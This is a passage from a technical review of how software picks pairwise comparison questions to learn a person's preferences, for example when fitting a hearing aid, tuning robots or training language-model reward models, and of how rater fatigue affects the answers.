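Expected improvement came eighth, barely ahead of random choice. This is surprising because it had halved the number of clicks in the image search described in the first section. The 2021 paper suggests that the rule often picks the same setting for both sides of the comparison, which wastes the question.

A version that chooses both options together has a different defect. Its score counts only improvements over the current best, so once the software knows that setting's utility well, including it in a question adds nothing to the score. This makes sense when an instrument measures utility directly, because there is no need to measure the same setting again. But when a person compares settings, leaving out the current best means the software learns how the new settings compare with one another but not whether any of them is an improvement. Astudillo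 and colleagues prove that, in some cases, the gap between the recommendation and the true best never closes, however many questions the person answers. They also prove that the gap shrinks to zero for EUBO under similar technical conditions.

They also tested the rules on six problems with four to seven parameters. For one problem, the researchers fitted a model to 100 real comparisons between animations of fire and used it as the simulated user. EUBO found the best options in five of the six problems, ahead of expected improvement and Thompson sampling. Expected improvement kept up at first, then stalled. Choosing each question with EUBO took 7 to 12 seconds.

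These tests are much longer than a fitting session. Wu and Gardner, like Astudillo and colleagues, began with four random questions per parameter, then used the rules to choose 100 or 150 more. With four parameters and forty questions in total, the same approach would leave only 24 questions to choose with the rule. The difference between expected improvement and EUBO might then be small, because it appears mostly in later rounds.

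### Comparing each new option with the last one

All of these rules can present two new options at a time, which wastes time when options are slow to make. In the plant-based meat trial described earlier, each sample took 5 to 10 minutes to produce and about as long to judge. If producing a sample and making a judgment each take 7.5 minutes, comparing two new samples takes 22.5 minutes, and comparing one new sample with the previous one takes 15. An eight-hour day would allow 32 comparisons with the previous sample, but only 21 between two new ones.

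Erarslan and colleagues simulated this trade-off using three versions of EUBO. The standard version made two new options for each question, the consecutive version made one new option and compared it with the previous one, and the third compared each new option with five earlier ones. They ran each version 30 times per test function at different costs.

- When only the person's judgments were expensive, two new options worked best, but the consecutive version was not far behind.
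- When making and judging an option cost about the same, the consecutive version was consistently the best.
- When making options cost far more than judging them, comparing each new one with several earlier ones worked best, and making two at a time was clearly the worst.

Erarslan and colleagues' own method uses information gain about the utility of the best setting, rather than about the person's whole preference function. One side of the next comparison is already fixed, so the software searches only for the new option. It also accounts for the "about equal" answer. A new option that is almost as good as the last one will probably get that answer, and the result is also predictable if the new option is far better or worse. The software therefore tends to choose an option that differs from the last one in utility by about the smallest amount the person can notice.

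To check whether this helped, the researchers compared their selection rule with two simpler ones that add a bonus for uncertainty, using the same preference model for all three. On a standard test function called Branin, the remaining gap to the best option after 30 questions was 0.020 with their rule, against 0.039 and 0.047 with the others. The final model also ordered 90% of random pairs correctly, compared with 65% and 54%. Results on two other functions followed the same pattern.

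The method has a weakness that matters for wearable devices. If the previous setting was bad, the person will prefer almost anything to it, so their answer is weak evidence that the new one is good. Their impression of one setting can also affect how they judge the next, which the model doesn't account for.

### When there are many parameters

One way to cope with many parameters is to search near a setting that already works fairly well. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) presents three methods of this kind. The most reliable overall uses a trust region, a box around the current best setting.

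1. The software picks a challenger from inside the box, using Thompson sampling or EUBO.
2. If the person prefers the challenger, it becomes the new center of the box.
3. After several wins in a row the box grows, and after several losses it shrinks.

The other two methods estimate which direction increases the person's utility. In one, the software compares the current setting with random nearby settings, one for each parameter. It then uses the Gaussian process to estimate the slope and curvature of the utility, and moves toward the predicted peak.

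Menn and colleagues tested these methods on artificial functions with up to 96 parameters and on two simulated walking robots, a one-legged robot with 33 parameters and a two-legged robot with 102. The trust-region method found the best final settings for both robots. The local methods also tried fewer bad settings along the way, which would matter to a person who has to experience each one.

The success of the local methods depended on where they started. For the robots, the software first tried five random settings per parameter and began from the best of them. On smooth functions with only two starting points, the purely local methods sometimes got stuck near a mediocre setting and did worse than methods that searched everywhere. Someone fitting a hearing aid could start from the settings calculated from the hearing test, although nobody tested the methods on a hearing aid.

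The number of questions is a bigger obstacle. The budget was ten comparisons per parameter, so four parameters would need forty. The two-legged robot needed 1,020, on top of its 510 starting trials. No real person answered any of them. LineCoSpar, an exoskeleton method covered in a later section, also narrows the search, but Menn and colleagues note that it has been scaled to only six parameters.

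A simulation can provide some of the missing information. In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) tuned how a self-driving car plans its path. A computer could easily score any setting with a rough formula for good driving. In one version of their model, the person's utility is a multiple of this score plus a correction, with separate Gaussian processes for the score and the correction. The software learns the general pattern from the scores and uses comparisons mainly to find where the person disagrees. They report that this greatly reduced the number of trials with a person. The reduction depends on having a score that tracks what people like, and such a score is harder to obtain for comfort or sound quality.

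### Choosing favorites from several images

When people can judge options side by side, the software can offer more than two. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) did this for people who had a particular picture in mind but couldn't get an image generator to produce it from a written description. In each of 50 rounds, the user saw four new images and chose one or more that came closest to the target.

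The software creates variations by shifting, stretching and bending the generator's internal representation of the image. To choose four, it first uses expected improvement to find one promising candidate. It then marks four points on the line between the current best image and this candidate, and moves each point a little in the directions that seem to affect the user's preference most. This keeps the four images different even when the candidate is close to the current best.

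Thirty volunteers compared the final images from eight methods with the targets, and each picked the two closest. The new method's win rate was 70.8%. The same software's win rate was 31.8% when an automatic measure of similarity to the target replaced the person making the choices. Another method that relied on people's choices had a win rate of 15.6%.

Four images per round also worked better than two. After 50 rounds, similarity to the target (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.94 with four images and 0.81 with two. But users with four images saw twice as many images in total, so the gain doesn't come only from better questions. On a second measure, where lower is better, six images were hardly better than four (0.54 against 0.55), and ten were worse (0.64). Rajagopalan and colleagues think people choose less reliably from so many images. Astudillo and colleagues likewise found in simulations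 that going from two options to four helped more than going from four to six.

In harder cases, the search stalled once the images were reasonably close to the target, because the options then looked equally good or equally bad to the user. The researchers suggest that some of these searches also needed more than 50 rounds. As in the earlier search for a matching material, users were working toward a target rather than judging by taste alone.

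### Questions that affect a treatment decision

Some decisions require knowing more than a single good setting but less than the full preference function. Treatments for Parkinson's disease, for example, differ in their benefits and side effects. A dopamine agonist might reduce a patient's tremor more than levodopa does but make their thinking worse. To choose between the two drugs, a clinician has to decide how much each change matters, but doesn't need a precise opinion about every combination of symptoms.

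Giordani, Even and colleagues designed a selection rule for this situation in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (October 2026). Each question describes two possible outcomes for a patient, using 13 measures such as tremor, sleep and hallucinations, and asks which is better. The clinician sees the patient's sex, age and time since diagnosis, but not which drug led to which outcome.

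1. From patient records, the software estimates the outcomes that each drug tends to produce in different kinds of patient.
2. It combines these with the preference model to estimate the probability that a patient's outcome on the agonist would be better than on levodopa. If this is above one half, it recommends the agonist.
3. For each possible question, it calculates the expected information gain about that probability, averaged over the patients who need a decision.
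4. The clinician answers the highest-scoring question, and the software updates the preference model.

Under this rule, a question can score zero even when its answer is very uncertain. For example, if two drugs have the same effect on sleep and mood, learning how a clinician weighs sleep against mood may not help choose between them. Ordinary information gain would still give a question about that tradeoff a positive score.

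The researchers tested their rule on records based on a real group of patients, but with a simulated clinician and simulated outcomes for both drugs. They compared it with random questions, ordinary information gain, and a rule that targets predictions about individual pairs of outcomes. Every method started with 20 random questions. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in the estimated probability after 80 comparisons, in percentage points.

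| Difference between the drugs | Random | Information gain | Individual predictions | Treatment decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Mild | 10.3 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Strong | 15.6 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 3.6 |

With a mild difference, the new rule was already more accurate after 40 comparisons. Its typical error was 7.9 points, compared with 11.5 for ordinary information gain, which did no better than random questions. After 80 comparisons, the loss from choosing the wrong drug was about a quarter as large with the new rule as with ordinary information gain.

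The new rule had no advantage over the other two selection rules when the drugs differed very little, which was the only case in which the researchers used the simulated outcomes unchanged. For the mild and strong cases, they added an effect that improved tremor and worsened thinking, more so in older patients. This created the kind of trade-off that the rule can use.

The simulated clinician was also easier to learn from than a real one might be. Its utility was a weighted sum of the symptoms, and it could consider 13 measures at once, which Giordani and colleagues acknowledge may be hard for a person. The model describes one average clinician, although real clinicians disagree. Because the software concentrates on the patients who need a decision, its preference model may be less accurate for types of patient who are rare in that group.

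## Do chosen questions beat random ones?

Choosing questions with a formula doesn't always help. For the simulated clinician in the previous section, choosing by ordinary information gain did no better than choosing at random after 40 comparisons. Random questions take no time to pick and don't depend on the preference model being right, so a selection rule is only worth using if it beats them.

### What a fair test needs

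A test that isolates the benefit of choosing questions meets five conditions.

- Both methods ask the same number of questions, including any random ones the software needs to get started.
- Both use the same preference model, so only the choice of questions differs.
- One method picks its questions at random. Beating another selection rule isn't enough, because both rules could be worse than random.
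- Real people answer.
- The researchers measure success on something the selection rule didn't choose, such as random pairs set aside beforehand.

The last condition matters because many rules choose questions whose answers the model can't predict. Scoring the model on those same questions would make a good rule look worse than one that picked obvious pairs.

Few tests meet all five. Biyik and colleagues had ten people judge robot movements, but their study included no random questions. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) isolated the choice of questions by replacing its selection rule with random sampling and leaving the rest of the system unchanged, but only in simulation.

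One obstacle to comparing chosen questions with random ones is that it takes many people. If chosen questions raised a model's accuracy from 80% to 85%, and each person answered ten test questions for each method, researchers would need about 90 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if the benefit varied from person to person.

### What the theory promises

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies utilities that are a weighted sum of known features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The goal may be to predict which of two options the person truly prefers, or to recover the weights. In passive learning, the pairs come from a source the software doesn't control, while in active learning the software can construct any pair. The table shows when a manageable number of answers is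 enough, meaning one that doesn't grow exponentially.

| Goal | Passive learning | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Predict preferences, answers without mistakes | Yes | Yes |
| Predict preferences, answers with mistakes | Only if the pairs are well spread | Yes, under conditions on the noise |
| Recover the weights, answers without mistakes | Not from every source of pairs | Yes |
| Recover the weights, answers with mistakes | Yes, if the pairs vary and the noise has a known, suitable form | Yes, by repeating questions |

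Passive prediction fails when the source supplies only near-ties, because every answer is then almost random. Recovering the weights can fail even if the person never makes a mistake. For example, if one setting in every pair is better on every feature, everyone chooses it whatever their weights, so the answers give no information about the person's weights.

Mistakes can help recover the weights, because under the Bradley–Terry model their frequency indicates how much the two options differ in utility. With varied pairs, the error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*m*/*n*), where *m* is the number of features and *n* is the number of answers.

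When the software picks the pairs and the person makes no mistakes, each question can halve the range of possible weights in one direction. With four features and a permitted error of 0.1, this takes 12 questions. If the person makes mistakes, Ge and colleagues' method has them answer each question many times, and the software takes the majority answer. To be 95% confident of the result, their formula requires more than 100,000 repetitions of each question at a scale of 1, and more than 1,000 at a scale of 10. The method shows that learning is possible in principle, but it needs too many repetitions to be used for fitting a device.

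Ge and colleagues conclude that their active method needs far fewer answers than passive learning under the Bradley–Terry model, but this doesn't seem to follow from their formula. With the logistic curve and a small permitted error *ε*, the number of repetitions grows in proportion to *m*/*ε*², at least as fast as the passive bound for varied pairs. When people make mistakes, these results therefore support choosing questions mainly to guard against a poor supply of pairs. If random pairs already vary widely, the results don't imply that choosing questions would greatly reduce the number of answers needed.

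### Tests on robots

In simulations, chosen questions often clearly outperform random ones. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated person working with a robot had to answer 958 random questions before the preference model's error fell to 10%. Choosing questions by information gain reduced that to 563, and a rule called boundary lookahead reduced it to 413. At about two minutes per question, boundary lookahead would take nearly 14 hours, 18.2 hours less than random questions. The advantage of information gain disappeared as the number of dimensions increased, and in the largest test it needed more questions than random choice.

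With the error-free simulated users described earlier, the batch method of Biyik and colleagues learned faster than random questioning, partly because many random questions were redundant. In two of the five tasks, however, choosing questions one at a time worked poorly. The software had to search a continuous range of movements and failed to find good questions, which can happen even when the rule for choosing them is sound.

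Choosing questions also helped when the software only had to identify the kind of user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) first trained a model on many users, then chose the questions expected to give the most information about a new user. With half as many answers, the robot performed as well as it did with random questions.

#### A benchmark on stored movements

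Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested rules for choosing comparisons using recorded movements. The software picked pairs of short clips, learned a reward from the answers, and trained a robot on the recordings using that reward. The researchers first found that in many standard tasks, a robot trained with a reward of zero everywhere did about as well as one trained with the true reward. Results on those tasks couldn't establish whether the software had learned anyone's preferences, so the researchers focused on five tasks in which the reward made a difference.

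The table compares random questions with questions chosen by two rules. One rule uses disagreement among seven neural networks, and the other uses information gain calculated from the same networks. A score of 100 means performance equal to training with the true reward, and 0 means performance equal to random behavior. Accuracy is the share of separate test pairs that the model ranked correctly after ten rounds of questions.

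| Task | Score, random | Score, disagreement | Score, information gain | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, disagreement | Accuracy, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 87% | 92% | 86% |
| Larger maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 69% | 78% | 82% |
| Running robot | 96 | 114 | 101 | 87% | 94% | 94% |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 84% | 88% | 86% |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 105 | 159 | 98% | 99% | 98% |

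The ten rounds totaled 15 questions in the mazes and 150 for the running robot. Shin and colleagues write that questions chosen by disagreement beat random ones in all five tasks, but in their results random questions scored higher in merging traffic. A more accurate preference model didn't always lead to better behavior. In the larger maze, the model trained on questions chosen by information gain ranked 82% of test pairs correctly, compared with 69% for random questions, but the robot scored about the same with both.

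The way the software estimated its uncertainty made a large difference. When it randomly switched off parts of a single network instead of training seven, questions chosen by information gain scored worse than random ones in all five tasks. The algorithm used to train the robot also mattered. With a different one, random questions scored 87 in the small maze, while questions chosen by disagreement among the seven networks scored 55. Each score is the average of only three runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

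Software gave all the answers behind the table, but Shin and colleagues also asked six people to teach a robot where to go in the larger maze. Each person judged 100 random pairs, and the researchers compared models trained on 15 of those answers, picked at random, by disagreement or by information gain. On a scale where the true reward gives 134.6, the average was 119.8 with random questions, 117.3 with disagreement and 116.8 with information gain. Random questions beat disagreement for four of the six people. The researchers point out that a selection rule has little choice when it can pick from only 100 pairs. When they pooled all 600 answers, disagreement and random questions did equally well.

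#### More recent tests with people

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduced the computation needed to estimate a neural network's uncertainty by tracking only a small number of combinations of its weights. Choosing questions helped with simulated users, but on real answers from crowd workers, none of the versions that chose their questions beat random selection.

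*CRED* (2026) reports a better result with people. Its 25 participants each answered six questions per task about a robot moving objects on a table or finding its way around. The new method recovered the intended rewards more accurately than two other ways of generating questions, although its lead over one of them was not significant in the table task. But the participants were told what to prefer, so the study didn't test how well the method learns personal taste.

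### Tests on language models

Developers of language models collect thousands of comparisons, so their results may not carry over to a few dozen answers from one person. But their tests are large enough to compare many selection rules under the same conditions.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight methods of choosing questions on two datasets, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model supplied the answers. The paper scored each method on how well it ranked new responses, so the test didn't depend on the chosen questions. D-optimality, a classical statistical rule, gave the best results, and the other methods were less stable. D-optimality favors pairs that differ in many ways but whose answer is still uncertain, and it selects a batch that covers different kinds of difference. In a small two-dimensional example, picking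 the pairs whose predicted answers were closest to 50:50 produced questions much like random ones.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models respond to the same prompts, then chose two responses per prompt for another language model to judge. They used the judgments to fine-tune one model directly and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in points out of 100.

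| How the software chose pairs | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely good response, one likely bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the fine-tuned model and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse fine-tuned model than choosing pairs at random, and a reward model that was about as good. Thompson sampling did worse on both, because it often paired two strong responses that differed too little for the model to learn much.

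The last two rules, which the researchers designed, did much better. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. These rules also gave the model better winning responses to learn from, which may explain part of the gain. Better responses would not help estimate someone's utilities, so the smaller gain for the reward model is more relevant here.

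*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing comparisons. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned from comparisons between responses they generated during training. The active method first picked the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. Models trained this way did not consistently win more comparisons than those trained with random selection, even with GPT-5 models as judges, and each round took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that a capable model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well. Active selection did keep the weakest model from losing its general abilities in some runs. The study tested only one active method, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from others.

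*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Its model needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match one that had learned from 200,000 in the conventional way. But the conventional method collected all its data before training, while the new one updated the model continuously, used a modified training signal, and chose pairs on which 100 small networks disagreed. The tenfold saving reflects all of these changes, not just the choice of pairs. A fairer comparison is with a version that also updated continuously but picked pairs at random. The researchers report that choosing pairs beat this version too. They also project a thousandfold saving by extrapolating to a million choices.

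### Simulated answers

Software gave all the answers in the language model tests described above and in most of the robot tests. The only people who answered questions in these tests were Shin and colleagues' six users, the crowd workers and the participants in *CRED*.

Testing on simulated answers favors selection rules over random questions. A simulated user typically has utilities that the model can represent and makes mistakes at the rate the response model predicts, if at all. A selection rule uses those same assumptions to decide which questions are informative, so it benefits when they are exactly right, while random choice doesn't use them. Asghari and colleagues partly addressed this by using a much larger model, trained on real human choices, to simulate people, but their simulated users still followed the Bradley–Terry formula.

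Simulated users may also have different preferences from real ones. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot movements with each movement's true score displayed above it. In some comparisons, most still preferred the lower-scoring movement because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. A simulated user that always picks the higher score would never make that choice. A later section describes a similar gap between simulated and human choices for retinal implants.

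### When the preference model has the wrong form

A selection rule relies on the preference model to find informative questions, so a wrong model can keep it from asking the questions that would reveal the error. Suppose a person's ideal is 3 on the five-setting device, but the software uses the earlier linear model, which can represent only a preference for higher or lower numbers. The most informative question then appears to be 1 against 5. The person likes these equally and picks each half the time, so the fitted model gives the setting number almost no weight. The same question still appears most informative, so the software keeps asking it. Random questions would soon include 1 against 3 and 3 against 5, and the answers would show that the person prefers the middle.

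Something similar may have happened in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. When boundary lookahead was used to choose the questions, a Gaussian process kept improving, but a linear model stopped improving while its error was still above 10%.

The obvious fix is a more flexible model, though it has more to learn from the same few answers. Asking some questions at random is another safeguard. If ten of forty questions are random, the software can check its predictions on them, and their answers remain useful if someone later fits a different model. Answers to chosen questions may not transfer as well. *ActiveDPO* (2025) found that different language models needed different comparisons to learn well.

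### When chosen pairs are harder to answer

Choosing questions only because their answers are uncertain tends to produce near-ties, which are hard to judge and reveal little. Choosing by information gain largely avoids near-ties, and people found the resulting questions easier than those chosen by volume removal. Participants in *CRED* also found its questions easier to judge and less mentally demanding than the alternatives. Melikidze and colleagues got their best results by looking for large differences in quality.

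But people may also struggle to choose between options that have little in common, like the harsh and the muffled hearing-aid programs described earlier, even though such choices would reveal a lot about their priorities. Researchers can't use the response model to find out how hard these pairs are, because it assumes how reliably people answer. They would have to give the same people both chosen and random questions, repeat some of each, and compare how often people give the same answer again.

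### When choosing questions biases the estimates

If earlier answers determine later questions, simple averages can be misleading. Suppose a person has no preference between settings A and B and picks each half the time. The software moves on if the person picks A, but asks one more time if they pick B. In half of all sessions, A wins the only comparison. In a quarter it wins one of two, and in a quarter it wins neither. A's win rate averaged across sessions is 62.5%, although the person likes both settings equally.

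The market researchers John Hauser and Olivier Toubia found a related problem in conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature of a product contributes to a buyer's utility (*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, 2005). One popular kind of survey showed people pairs of options and asked how strongly they preferred one. It chose pairs that the current estimates rated about equal, a method called utility balance. An error in an early answer affects which pairs look balanced, so later questions depend on that error. Hauser and Toubia showed that this makes less important features look too important relative to the others. In one set of real data, people answered the balanced questions no more accurately than questions fixed in advance. However, the biases they found in practice were only about as large as the errors in people's answers.

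Bayesian updating deals with much of the problem. The software chooses each question using only the answers it has already recorded, so the likelihood of the answers is the same as if someone had fixed the questions in advance. In the example with A and B, suppose every probability of picking A, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely beforehand. The estimated probability is then 67% after one answer of A, 50% after B and then A, and 25% after B twice. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these estimates average 52%, much closer to the true 50% than the 62.5% from counting wins.

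The remaining two points are a bias for this person, but the estimates are correct on average across everyone the prior describes. This holds only if the prior and response model are correct and the software keeps every answer that influenced its choice of questions. If it used the first ten answers to choose the rest and then discarded those ten, the estimates could be biased on average.

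## Tired answers, and when to stop asking

Bayes' rule gives an answer the right weight only if the response model has the right scale, the parameter for how consistently the person answers. Most systems keep the scale fixed for a whole session, but tiredness or boredom moves a person's choices closer to chance even though their utilities stay the same.

### What a tired answer is worth

The software can model fatigue by replacing the fixed scale *k* in the Bradley–Terry formula with a scale *k*ₜ that depends on the question number *t*.

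On the five-setting device, a first question comparing settings 2 and 4 provides 0.38 bits of information if the scale is 1. If fatigue halves the scale, the same question provides only 0.13 bits, so three tired answers provide about as much information as one fresh answer. Halving the scale again leaves less than a tenth of the original information.

Software that ignores fatigue becomes overconfident. When a tired person answers "2 over 4", the odds that the ideal is 2 rather than 4 should rise by a factor of 2.7, but the software raises them by a factor of 7.4. If all settings were equally likely beforehand, it now gives a 10% chance that the ideal is 4 or 5, when the correct figure is 22%. The error compounds with each answer, so after three tired answers of "2 over 4", the software puts the odds at about 400 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. It then stops asking about settings 4 and 5, although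 either could still be the best.

Using an average scale for the whole session gives the fresh answers too little weight and still gives the tired ones too much.

### Evidence from surveys

The best-known evidence of fatigue comes from transport research. Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue effects*, analyzed 2,929 choices by 243 rail travelers in the Netherlands. (Mark Bradley is not the Bradley of the Bradley–Terry model.) Each traveler answered 10 to 16 questions about hypothetical train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of changes and comfort.

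Bradley and Daly fitted one set of weights to everyone's answers, with a separate scale for each question number. Choices alone can't determine the absolute scale, but they can show how it changes during a session if the utilities stay the same. The table sets the scale to 1 for the second and third answers and leaves out the first question because its answer was obvious. The right-hand column applies the same decline to the five-setting device.

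| Answer number | Relative scale | Bits from comparing settings 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 4–5 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 6–7 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 8–9 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| 10–11 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 12–13 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 14 or later | 0.36 | 0.07 |

By the twelfth answer, a question would provide about a sixth of the information it would have provided at the start. Bradley and Daly recommend asking for no more than about ten comparisons, though they expect the number to vary with the difficulty of the choices.

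Allowing for fatigue barely changed the travelers' estimated preferences. The estimated value of an hour of travel time was 11.24 guilders, compared with 11.60 under a constant scale. Bradley and Daly think the random order of the questions may have prevented a bias. Adaptive software doesn't ask questions in random order. If its later questions concentrate on the most promising settings, it will choose between those settings using answers people gave when they were tired.

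Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. The travelers kept answering until the software could infer their full ranking of nine services, which took about 13 questions each out of 36 possible pairs. The pairs left until late in the session were probably close together in that person's own ranking. A model that uses the same weights for everyone could make answers to these near-ties look careless. Bradley and Daly tested their method on artificial answers with a constant scale and found no decline. But they generated those answers for the same pairs the travelers had seen, so the test might have missed this problem.

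Daly later returned to the question in *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012), which analyzes five surveys from four countries. People answered 8 to 16 questions each, in random order. None of the surveys showed a consistent decline in scale, and some showed signs of learning. In one group of drivers in Atlanta, the scale was 23% higher at the eighth question than at the first.

A falling scale can have causes other than fatigue. Among Danish travelers who weren't commuting, the scale dropped by about two thirds between the first question and the second, far too early for fatigue. Hess and colleagues traced this to the first question, in which people strongly favored the option on the left.

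One suggested explanation for the 1994 result is that people got bored, because the same nine services kept reappearing. Adaptive software could also bore people, since some selection rules include the current best setting in every question.

Averages can hide the people who do get tired. In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) studied choices about protecting rare fish in Ireland. Their model allowed preferences and scale to differ between the early, middle and late questions, and estimated how many people followed each pattern. About two thirds were stable throughout. Most of the others seemed to learn at the start and tire toward the end.

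Longer surveys don't necessarily exhaust people. In 2015, political scientists had more than 6,500 people choose online between two hypothetical presidential candidates, 30 times each. Among the participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the candidates' education and party explained 10.4% of the variation in the first choice, 7.9% in the second and 7.5% in the thirtieth. Almost all of the decline came between the first and second choices. But these participants had a lot of practice with surveys, and the comparison was familiar.

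### When each comparison takes effort

These survey findings may not apply well to fitting a device. A survey respondent reads two descriptions, which stay on the screen until they decide. Someone comparing walking patterns has to walk with each one, which tires them physically as well as mentally. Physical tiredness can also change what they actually prefer. A lower scale can't represent that change, which the next section covers.

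Adaptive sessions also make fatigue harder to recognize. As the software narrows its search, the options tend to become more alike, so people would answer less consistently even if they weren't tired.

#### People with paralysis

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, measured how burdensome comparisons are for people who need more effort to answer them. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen. They each used three methods, in varying order, to express preferences about its speed, how often it gave notifications and how close it came to them.

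- A questionnaire asked them to choose a level for each behavior in seven situations. This took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds.
- Pairwise comparisons covered every pair, for a total of 153. The researchers stopped the session after 30 minutes, by which point participants had completed 41 on average, or one about every 44 seconds.
- With the language-based method, participants watched the task in stages and said or typed whatever they thought. This took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average, and their comments ranged from 4 to 226 words.

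Participants rated the language-based method as less demanding than comparisons on every part of the NASA Task Load Index. Language models turned the comments into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching the person from the side. The participants and three occupational therapists rated these rules favorably.

The test put pairwise comparisons at a disadvantage. The software did not choose informative pairs, and the 30-minute session was almost five times as long as the language-based one. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen comparisons would demand too much of these users, but they didn't test any. They measured workload but not the consistency of the answers, so the study doesn't show how far the scale fell. They also didn't compare the robot behaviors that the three methods would have produced.

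The study shows that forty comparisons can be a heavy burden, although the healthy participants in the game controller study made forty in under 13 minutes and reported little frustration. One person with paralysis found the language-based method unusually tiring right after doing the comparisons, so fatigue from one task may carry over to the next.

#### Long runs of the same answer

Tired people may also start answering automatically. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three students' labels for 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students labeled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for unclear cases. After a training round, they worked through seven batches over about ten weeks.

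On average, the students gave the same label to about 1.4–1.5 tweets in a row in the training round and 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three students. Their agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last.

Longer runs don't prove fatigue, because a batch with more tweets of one kind would also produce them. If the tweets had arrived in random order with the final mix of labels, careful students would have produced runs averaging about 1.6.

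The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 65 when they were more than a day apart. The later batches also had the longest gaps, so it is hard to separate the effect of the gap from that of a batch coming later. The students became faster, but speed was a poor warning sign of disagreement because they worked just as quickly on tweets they agreed about as on those they didn't.

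A run of answers in the same position is easier to interpret if the software randomizes which option appears first, because a careful person should then choose each position equally often. A run of ten would occur by chance in only about 3% of forty-question sessions, so the software could reasonably suggest a break at that point.

#### Errors in one direction

A lower scale represents more random answers, but fatigue could also push answers in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) raise this possibility in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* for people who compare language model responses. If stressful work makes raters favor a certain kind of response, collecting more answers under the same conditions won't remove the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests of this idea but report no results.

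Someone fitting a device might mistakenly choose whichever setting they tried last because the first is hard to remember. Randomizing the order keeps this habit from consistently favoring one setting. The software can also account for a preference for one position in the order by adding a constant to the utility difference in the response model.

### Allowing for fatigue

#### A scale that changes over time

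The simplest correction is to let *k*ₜ fall during the session. The software can't estimate a separate scale for every question from one person's forty answers, because each question number has only one answer. It can instead use a simple curve, such as a constant scale followed by a steady decline, with the curve's values set from a pilot study. If the person doesn't tire, this correction gives their later answers too little weight.

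A falling scale should also affect which questions the software asks. Before the person has answered any questions, at a scale of 1, comparing settings 1 and 5 provides about 1.4 times as much information as comparing settings 2 and 4. At half that scale, it provides twice as much. The software should therefore give a tired person clearer comparisons.

Early answers are usually the most reliable, so it makes sense to ask the most important questions near the beginning. The evidence that people learn the task as they answer suggests starting with one or two practice questions that don't count.

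#### Repeated questions

Repeating some early questions shows whether the person has become less consistent. Repeat agreement is the share of repeated comparisons on which they give the same answer both times. If they pick the better option 88% of the time when fresh, they will agree with themselves on 79% of repeats while still fresh. If the scale has halved by the time of the repeat, agreement falls to 68%.

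Researchers can't reliably detect this difference in one person from a few repeats. For an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 230 repeats of each kind, which they could collect from a group in a pilot study. People may also remember their first answer and give it again, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

Repeating a question uses up part of the query budget and reveals less about the person's utilities than the best new question would. But it is one of the few ways to tell fatigue apart from harder questions, because the options are the same each time.

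#### Rest

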